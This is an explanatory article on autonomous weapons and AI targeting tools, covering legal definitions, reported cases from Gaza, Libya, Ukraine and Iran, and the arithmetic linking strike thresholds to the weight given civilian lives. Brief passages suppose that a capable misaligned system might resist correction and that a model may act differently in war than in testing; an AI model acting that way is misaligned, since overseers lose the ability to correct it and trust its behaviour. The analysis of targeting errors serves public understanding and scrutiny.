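# AI decisions to kill in war and the risk that powerful systems value human life differently from people

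## What is the worry about machines that decide to kill?

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Crude ones have existed for generations. Newer ones combine sensors with artificial intelligence (AI), and armed forces also use AI separately from the weapons themselves, to identify possible targets and plan attacks. In August 2026, the United Nations and the Red Cross jointly warned that machines might soon choose on their own which people to attack, a step they called a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

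People object to weapons that decide to kill on many grounds, including accidents, arms races and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a wrongful death. A more specific concern is that a mistake in programming or training might leave a system weighing human lives differently from the way people would. The more powerful the system, the more people it could kill before anyone corrected the mistake.

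### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on a definition for use in international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Two definitions come up most often.

One definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon strikes when a sensor reading, such as heat, shape, speed or weight, matches a general "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), from the British weapons-law campaign group Article 36, describes such a profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The person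 who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will meet those conditions, or when. The ICRC's definition does not require AI, so it includes land mines. An anti-personnel mine is autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it", as Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations says in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026).

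The other definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on these weapons. It covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator". The directive's glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the change probably matters little.

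The two definitions sound alike but differ in some cases. The US directive does not apply to mines, and its definition depends on who selected the target. If an operator has selected an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, the weapon is only semi-autonomous. A model of tank is too broad to count as a group, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model would be autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in between, where a commander sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether drones that then hunt the tanks one by one are still attacking a group the commander chose.

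A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans, which a person then approves or rejects. It might analyze drone video and intercepted signals to produce a ranked list of buildings for an officer. Both the ICRC and the Pentagon distinguish such software from autonomous weapons because a person still chooses the target. But the ICRC lists it as a separate concern because its output can be unreliable and hard to predict.

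Specialists describe the person's role by position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing.

- In the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Altius drone, from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call.
- On the loop, a person watches and can only veto. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, work this way.
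- Out of the loop, a person has no part after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them.

How closely the operator controls the weapon is partly a matter of choice. Anduril has marketed the Altius drone with its operator on the loop, and the drone could carry out a whole mission alone, but Just Security reports that its users keep the operator in the loop. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, a Defense Department official says that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service says does not mean manual control of the weapon. Senior officials can approve a weapon with nobody in the loop.

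### The rules of war in brief

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, including the rules that protect civilians. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless.

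Lawful attacks sometimes kill civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm an attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No treaty sets a number for "excessive".

Precautions in attack are the steps planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons, timing and methods that limit civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

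The ICRC stresses that these legal duties fall on the people who use a weapon, however sophisticated it is. The duties are hard to meet with an autonomous weapon, because a commander who cannot know what will trigger a strike has to judge, when activating it, every strike it might make across the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

Surrender shows how hard that can be. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as a soldier about to aim one. Even a white flag is ambiguous. Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France read it as surrender. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such judgements to numerical values in a target profile. This conclusion is partly a forecast about technology and partly a reading of the law, so better sensors and software could weaken it. It describes the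 weapons now in service fairly well, which is one reason armed forces mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians.

### Where software gets its priorities

An objective function is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximize. A program for planning air strikes might gain one point for every missile launcher it expects to destroy and lose ten for every civilian death it predicts. It then searches for the plan with the highest score. One civilian death cancels out ten launchers because somebody typed in that number. If the program's casualty estimate leaves out people asleep in nearby buildings, their deaths don't lower the score, though no one intended that. Engineers call this kind of gap between the objective they wrote down and what they wanted a specification error.

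Much modern software is trained rather than written line by line by a person. Engineers supply a very large number of examples, or let the system act in a simulation and score the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, which can run to billions, until the output scores well. The engineers know what they rewarded, but they can't tell what the system learned just by reading those numbers.

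A language model is a system that developers train on huge amounts of text, first to predict the next word and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Recent models also make plans and operate other software. They quickly became part of military debates. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute that included the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Scale AI, another American company, promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside human officers.

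A system is misaligned when it acts on aims or priorities different from those its designers or users intended. It need not be malicious or conscious. A misaligned system may work very well while pursuing the wrong aim, unlike a drone whose jammed rudder keeps it from doing what its software directs.

### The concern as four claims

The worry about machines and human life is really a chain of claims:

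1. Armed forces are delegating lethal decisions to software.
2. The software's priorities come from programming or training, and both are imperfect.
3. Errors in programming or training can make the software treat human lives as people would not.
4. Greater capability makes the result worse and harder to correct.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

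The ICRC dislikes the word "decision" for what these weapons do, because a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. That is legally correct, but the person who lays a mine or launches a Harpy drone does not pick the victim. Even when that choice is fully delegated to a weapon, it can still have the priorities its designers intended. The Harpy's designers wanted a drone that dives at radar transmitters, and it does so, which means that anyone who objects to the result disagrees with the people who ordered it.

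Some programming errors don't affect how a system treats lives. A bug that makes a drone mistake a wooden decoy for a tank wastes the drone, and other bugs stop a system from firing when it lawfully could. The concern holds only if some errors affect the part of the system that decides who is a target or how much a death counts.

Errors of that kind might still do only limited harm. Suppose faulty recognition software in a warship's gun makes it fire on a fishing boat. People die, but the gun cannot leave the ship, a sailor can switch it off, and engineers can replace the software. Greater capability might even help, since a better system could tell a fishing boat from an attack craft. So the claim that more powerful systems are more dangerous needs a separate argument. One argument is that a capable system acts in more places, and faster than people can check. A more speculative argument,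 from the theory of how AI systems acquire goals, is that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims might resist correction.

The worry also applies when nobody has formally delegated the decision to kill. If an officer approves whatever a decision-support system proposes, the system's errors still reach the battlefield.

### What "valuing life differently" could mean

People who say that a machine values life differently may have any of three situations in mind.

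In the simplest case, the system only matches patterns and has no concept of life. A mine's fuse responds to weight, so saying that the mine values a child less than a soldier is a figure of speech. The autonomous weapons that the ICRC lists as already in use, such as mines, defensive guns and certain loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), are mostly of this kind. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon designed to detect utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers that strikes similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. That weapon doesn't rank civilians low, because it has no category for them. The obvious remedy is to limit where, when and against what such weapons may be used.

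A second possibility is that the system applies weights people set, as the planning program does with its ten points per civilian death. The number might be a typing error. It might be exactly what a commander wanted, in which case the software works as intended and the moral objection is to the commander's choice. Or the number might be defensible, and the software might apply it more evenly than frightened or vengeful soldiers would.

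The third possibility is a general-purpose model with learned preferences. Suppose an analyst asks a language model to rank twenty possible strikes. Nobody has told the model how to value a life, but its rankings could imply a value. By comparing many such choices, researchers can estimate an exchange rate between lives, meaning how many lives in one group the model treats as equal to one life in another. Experiments are needed to tell whether such a pattern is a stable preference or only reflects how the question was worded. An engineer can read a target profile or a weight in a file, but has to infer learned preferences from the model's behaviour, and the model may behave differently in a war than in a test.

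Fears about very powerful AI are mostly about the preferences it learns. Most of what is known about autonomous weapons in combat concerns pattern matching, so a case like a mine killing a farmer is almost no help in predicting what a language model would do with an air force.

### Who presses the concern and who rejects it

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Jones (2021) writes in *An introduction to the issue of Autonomous Weapons* that algorithms are "incapable of comprehending the value of human life". He wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. The Congressional Research Service counts about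 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a pre-emptive ban. Most of these critics fear machines that understand too little. Researchers who study misalignment use some of the same slogans, but they tend to fear a machine that understands people well and has other priorities. The US government does not support a ban, and argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, finds the charge of repugnance unproven but considers the weapons' unpredictability a real moral problem. He also thinks that talk of deaths for which nobody is responsible excuses the people who deploy the weapons too readily, since they know in advance that the machine may do something they did not foresee.

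## How far have decisions to kill been handed to machines?

Warships have carried guns that fire by themselves since about 1980. Much less is publicly known about how often software chooses which people die. The evidence is mainly a leaked account from Gaza, a few ambiguous lines about Libya, a drone maker's story, a forensic investigation in Ukraine and press reports from the US war against Iran.

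### Guns and missiles that fire at incoming threats

The Phalanx close-in weapon system is a gun that defends many American and allied warships against missiles. A missile may come over the horizon less than two minutes before it hits, and a crew that had to discuss each one would sometimes lose the ship, so the gun has an automatic mode. In this mode, its radar searches for objects, its software compares their speed and course with those of an attacking missile, and the gun fires on any that match. People switch the mode on and can switch it off, but while it is on, the software decides what to shoot and when. Navies and manufacturers describe this openly, and nobody disputes it.

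Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, also depends on a judgement about which places are worth protecting. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, and because interceptors are expensive, the battery normally does not fire at rockets heading for areas that people have mapped as open ground. After a rocket killed a man in a Bedouin village in the Negev desert in July 2014, Israeli civil-rights campaigners complained that villages without official recognition counted as open ground. If they were right, the software worked as instructed, and the objection is to how people had classified the villages.

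When these weapons go wrong by themselves, they usually mistake one thing for another. In February 1991 the American battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, against an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on a nearby frigate, in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds. A Pentagon report on the Gulf War recorded no injuries. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Together these incidents killed many people, but the crews' trust in their equipment played as large a part as the equipment itself.

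Most governments tolerate such weapons because they aim at missiles and aircraft near something the crew is defending. But drones with AI can select and attack a target that nobody chose in advance, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the news agency AFP in a report that Al-Monitor republished.

### Target lists in Gaza

Lavender is a decision-support system and did not fire weapons itself. According to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, it helped the Israeli military choose which men in Gaza to bomb after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Abraham published his account in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously.

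By their account, the software worked through surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained it on data about known members. Changing phones often, or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, could raise a person's score. Officers chose the score at which somebody became a target, and lowering it added people to the target list. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 names.

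About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and concluded that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, one officer could have checked all 37,000 names on the list in about 206 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly labelled. This is not a count of deaths, because the military did not bomb everyone on the list.

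Another program, which the army called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home, and the air force often struck him there. The officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 to kill a senior commander. A separate system called the Gospel proposed buildings to attack.

The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that the military does not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

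The first of these denials is hard to reconcile with a public lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, which the Guardian later reported. There, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown members of militant groups during fighting in Gaza in 2021. The officer added that people made the decisions. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order at the start of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. So there is evidence beyond Abraham's sources for both some such ranking tool and the high casualty limits. But the 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second reviews rest mainly on what a few anonymous officers remembered, and practice may have varied between units and over time.

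Even in the most damning account, a person formally approved every strike. The Lavender software proposed names, and officers set the score that made someone a target, the number of bystanders who could die with them, and the amount of checking. But 20 seconds of checking is enough to confirm a target's sex and very little else, so for many of the men on the list, Lavender's score probably determined whether they were approved as targets.

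### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely reported claim that a drone had hunted people by itself came from Libya. In 2020 the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish support, drove back the army of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel of experts described the retreat in a March 2021 report, and ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage. The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and can fly manually or autonomously. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

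The passage supports much less than the headlines that followed about the first killer robot. The word "or" leaves open which aircraft did the hunting. "Remotely engaged" suggests that a person was controlling the aircraft at least some of the time. The line about connectivity describes what the drones could do, so their operators could still have flown every attack by hand.

The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an analysis from the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, noted that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. A news report collected in the AI Incident Database made the same point and added that the United Nations declined to comment. The manufacturer's chief executive later told Nikkei Asia that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button, though a company facing that accusation would probably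 say so whether or not it was true.

If a Kargu-2 attacked on its own in Libya, people chose the battlefield and the time, and the software selected the truck or soldier to hit. Wreckage could not show whether this happened, because the same drone can attack autonomously or under an operator's control. The Libyan case is reasonable evidence that an army had such a weapon near a battle in 2020, but poor evidence that it killed anyone on its own.

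### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area for targets.

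Kokhanovskyy said the drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He also said that everything the drone saw would be killed. People therefore decided where the drones would go and that they could attack anything recognisable as a target there. This delegates more to the machine than a Phalanx or Lavender does, because the software chose which particular person to hit and no one could watch or veto the attack.

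The only evidence is the word of Kokhanovskyy, who co-owns a company called Aero Center. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* (in Hungarian) reports that the company took no part in the test, although he said he knew of it first-hand. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), because Ukraine's official position is that it does not field such weapons.

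The deaths are also inferred. The Ukrainians had no video of the attack, so they sent piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the swarm's ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Chasiv Yar was one of the most heavily contested towns on the front, so a pilot who arrived later could see bodies and a burnt-out truck but would find it hard to tell which weapon was responsible. Later accounts are more definite. dev.ua reports that Kokhanovskyy claimed several soldiers, and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states as fact that the swarm killed at least two.

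Still, the story is plausible, since it requires only a cheap drone, a program that recognises people and vehicles, and a commander willing to use them. dev.ua mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had already found and attacked vehicles without human help. A drone maker has a commercial reason to boast about autonomy, but this boast is awkward for his government, which reportedly forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack on people. Kokhanovskyy said the project had gone no further because of such restrictions. Other officials at the London event indicated that the government and defence companies were discussing whether to relax them.

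### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. A New York Times investigation, published on 24 August, drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has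 inflicted without a human in the loop.

Operators sent the drone to that petrol station, but on the final approach, software was to choose the exact point to hit. Russian engineers had trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone's computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed this from photographs and said that it does not sell the module in Russia, but that resellers make it easy to buy.

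Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news site, explains why the investigators think nobody was flying the drone. It belonged to a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Their computers held pictures of the terrain, which would let them navigate by sight, and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The Russians had not encrypted the pictures or the code.

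This evidence is much stronger than a vendor's recollection, but it has gaps. All the forensic work comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The reporters saw and photographed two wrecked drones with their Nvidia modules, but Meduza points out that the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Accounts also differ on which drones' computers the investigators examined. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says they examined modules from this attack as well as from intact test drones. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news-agency report, mentions only drones that had failed to explode. If Tu.no is right, the propane tanks are evidence of what this type of drone looks for, and it is an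 inference, though a fairly safe one, that the drone in the fatal attack was looking for the same thing.

The drone never reached its target. It failed to clear an apartment building near the petrol station, hit a wall and exploded close to people sheltering below. Tu.no reports that it crashed and that its remains killed the three, which suggests falling debris. The Insider attributes the deaths to the blast, and CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone exploded on hitting the wall and scattered shrapnel, and that Bubynets died in hospital. The Norwegian report may be a loose summary of the same event, since fragments from an exploding drone are also its remains. Most likely, the warhead detonated at the wall and the blast or fragments killed them.

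The software may have chosen a propane tank, but no account suggests that it chose these three people, or that it weighed their lives and found them unimportant. They died because the drone could not fly round a building, and a drone with a human pilot can hit a wall too. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They had also selected a petrol station in a city, where a successful attack on full propane tanks could easily have killed more people than the crash did. Who should be held legally responsible for deaths like these is a separate question.

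It is unclear how often such drones fly. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials believe that Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine is testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths. Both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to keep a drone locked on to a target that an operator has already picked.

### Language models and the war against Iran

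General-purpose language models quickly entered the targeting process in an advisory role. Soon after the United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Anthropic's model Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, while the company and the Pentagon were in dispute over its military use. The Washington Post reported in March that Claude was being used within Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, and that the two together had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

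Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the command, confirmed that his forces used AI tools to sift large amounts of data. He said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

Cooper's assurance is probably true, but Lavender shows that a final decision can amount to very little. The US military said that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many work at once and planners will have prepared much of the list months earlier. It would be useful to know how often officers rejected or reordered the targets the software proposed, but the reports do not give a figure.

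On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated intelligence that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring naval base. The inquiry, as reported, did not trace the error to Claude. An outdated record could mislead a careful analyst as well as a language model, and better values would have helped only if they had led one of them to check the building again.

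AI can also help write a weapon's software without running on the weapon itself. In September 2026 the Guardian reported a statement by Anthropic that Russian developers had used AI to build software for kamikaze drones. AI used this way makes no decisions at the moment of attack, although a mistake in the code could still determine who dies.

### Has a machine with values of its own killed anyone?

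No death on the public record shows a machine giving human lives a different weight from the one its makers or users intended. To do that, a machine would need some representation of the people it might kill. As far as anyone has reported, the Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained to recognise objects to attack, but not to turn away from bystanders. The drones near Bakhmut, if the story is true, could recognise soldiers, but their makers intended them to kill those soldiers. In Gaza, officers explicitly set how many civilian deaths were acceptable.

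Lavender does include one mistake of the kind that worries people. An officer told Abraham that the engineers who trained it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who dig people out of bombed buildings, among the examples of militants. Software trained that way will tend to give high scores to other people who live and communicate as rescue workers do. This could happen without anyone wanting rescue workers dead, and a general who read the orders would have found nothing wrong with them. Lavender is a classifier and does not assess what a rescue worker's life is worth, but its training moved people across the law's most important line, from civilian to combatant.

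The lack of a known case is much weaker evidence about language models than about simple drones. Any single ranking of targets by a model could look sensible to the officer who approves it. A consistent bias against one group of people would show up only across many recommendations, and armies keep records of these secret.

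## How can a programming error change which lives a weapon protects?

Targeting software turns sensor data into a score and attacks, or recommends an attack, if the score is high enough. A mistake anywhere in that calculation can change who dies, and so can a setting that works as the engineer intended.

### From a picture to an attack

A drone might use a camera to search for enemy fighters. A trained program called a detector scans each image for shapes that resemble the people and vehicles in its training examples and draws a box around each one. A classifier then scores how well the contents of each box match the labels it has learned, such as "armed fighter", "unarmed person" or "truck". The system follows each box from frame to frame and combines the scores, perhaps with other evidence such as a phone signal, into a single number, p. This number is supposed to be the probability that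 the person is a combatant.

Engineers have to calibrate a classifier's raw scores before they can treat them as probabilities. They adjust the scores until nine in ten of the people who score 0.9 are combatants. To do this, they need examples whose true labels they know, and those are scarce in war.

The system then compares p with a threshold. If p is higher, a decision-support system puts the person on a list for an officer, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks. If p is lower, the system moves on to the next box.

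### What a threshold implies about a life

Suppose a commander gives the value B to a correct strike on a combatant and the cost C to killing a civilian by mistake. A weapon that fires gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. If holding fire gains and loses nothing, firing is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the weapon should fire when

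p > C / (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. If a wrongful death is as bad as 19 correct strikes are good, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If it is only as bad as four correct strikes are good, the threshold falls to 4/5, or 0.80.

A threshold also implies how much a civilian's life counts relative to a correct strike. At 0.95, killing a civilian is treated as being as bad as 19 correct strikes are good. If an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.80, perhaps because the system missed too many targets, that number falls to four. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 looks like fine-tuning, but it raises the number from 19 to 99. Many ordinary classifiers choose the likelier of two labels. That default is sensible for sorting photographs, but in a weapon it amounts to a threshold of 0.5, which treats a wrongful death as exactly as bad as a correct strike is good.

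The formula omits bystanders. It also omits the harm that holding fire can do if the person is about to shoot somebody, though a commander can allow for that by raising B. A weapon that fires when a number is high enough needs a threshold, and the threshold implies how many successful strikes outweigh a civilian's death, even if everyone involved finds the idea repellent. Many people would deny that any number of strikes could, and the law does not give one. It requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, without saying how much doubt.

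### How an accurate system can flag more civilians than combatants

The problem is much worse when targets are rare. In a district of 10,000 people, 100 of them combatants, software might detect 90 per cent of the combatants and misidentify only 1 per cent of the civilians as combatants. It would then flag 90 combatants and 99 of the 9,900 civilians.

More than half of the people the software flags are civilians. Yet it classifies 9,891 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy.

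The share of the software's flags that are correct depends on the proportion of combatants in the population, known as the base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were combatants, the same software would flag 900 of them and 90 civilians, so 91 per cent of its flags would be correct. With only ten combatants, about 8 per cent would be correct. An army could therefore test the software near a trench line, find it reliable, then use it unchanged in a city and kill mostly civilians.

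For 95 per cent of the flags in the original district to be right, the software could misidentify only about one civilian in 2,100, instead of one in 100. Adding a second check is an easier way to reach that accuracy. If another sensor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag the same 81 combatants and about one civilian. But different sensors often make mistakes about the same people. A rescue worker who moves like a militant on video may well have a militant's pattern of phone calls too.

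Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy was the share of flagged names that were correct, which already reflects the base rate. If the figure had been the share of combatants detected, it would have given no indication of how many civilians were on the list.

### A weight that people set openly

For years, the American military required a higher command to approve any strike expected to kill more civilians than a set number, called the non-combatant casualty value.

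Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, traces the idea of preset limits on civilian deaths to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. The crew of an armed Predator drone had identified a man getting into a car in Kandahar as the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians. The general in charge held fire, and Omar drove away. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six and only four civilians were present, a commander could tell the lawyers that the question was settled. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran the Predator cell that day, said the lawyers had wanted "to quantify the morality" of such decisions, and he thought the numbers took too little account of the confusion of war.

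The values were usually secret, and those that are public come from leaks, interviews and a few declassified documents. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) takes two early figures from a legal scholar's review of leaked material. Military Times (2016) interviewed serving and retired officials, and BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* adds figures from a declassified investigation and WikiLeaks.

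| Campaign | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, Drinkall, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2008 | 35 for urban strikes | Drinkall |
| Afghanistan, around 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | Military Times, BuzzFeed News |
| Islamic State in Iraq, early 2015 | 0 | BuzzFeed News |
| Islamic State, from late 2015 | Up to 10 in some areas | Military Times |

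The disagreement about Afghanistan may not be an error, because the values varied with the target and the mission. According to Gersten, the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

A former military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the value was meant to determine only who could approve an attack, not whether it could go ahead. Lawyers still had to judge proportionality below the limit, and a senior officer could approve a strike above it. But an intelligence official heard a drone operator say that his team could shoot "as long as it's under 10". Gersten recalled asking for a higher value on many occasions, sometimes waking a general in the middle of the night, and getting approval "100 times out of 100".

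These numbers also show that people do not weigh civilian lives evenly. Officials told Military Times that the casualty value depended partly on how sensitive the local population was to foreign troops. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) calculated that American policy in 2016 tolerated the deaths of 112 Iraqi or Syrian civilians for each American civilian. That claim goes further than a casualty value can support, because the value determines who must approve a strike and doesn't measure what the strike would achieve. Still, anyone comparing how a machine and people weigh lives has to specify which people and which year they mean.

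Including bystanders in the threshold formula exposes another inconsistency. The Israeli army reportedly accepted 15 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant. If the chance that the target is a militant is 0.9, such a strike is worthwhile only if 0.9 × B exceeds 15.1 × C (fifteen bystanders, plus a one-in-ten chance that the target is himself a civilian). A civilian death must then count for less than about a seventeenth as much as a successful strike. Yet a threshold of 0.9 for identifying the target implies that a civilian death counts as much as nine successful strikes, which is about 150 times as much. An army could defend the difference, since the law and many moral philosophers distinguish between aiming at a civilian and foreseeing that one will die nearby. But programmers could easily put both numbers into the same system without anyone having decided that the two values should differ.

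People disagree about whether casualty values saved lives. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero backfired because it prolonged the campaign and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018, saying it had found them neither effective nor useful.

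A casualty value also depends on an accurate estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. Even a limit of zero cannot protect people whom the estimate leaves out. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said his team used old census figures. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives in the building and killed more than 100 civilians sheltering there. The general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians.

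### Wiener's war game

In May 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Science* that a machine might pursue the wrong quantity. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) started from a program that played checkers. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors such as pieces gained, and it adjusted the weights using past games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

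Wiener expected armies to use learning machines in nuclear war. He thought the machines would have to practise on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win a "nominal victory on points" while destroying the country.

Wiener also imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before learning that it should have stopped six months earlier. He was partly concerned about speed, because people can correct a wrong purpose if they notice it in time, but a fast machine may finish the job first. He therefore advised being quite sure that the purpose put into such a machine "is the purpose which we really desire".

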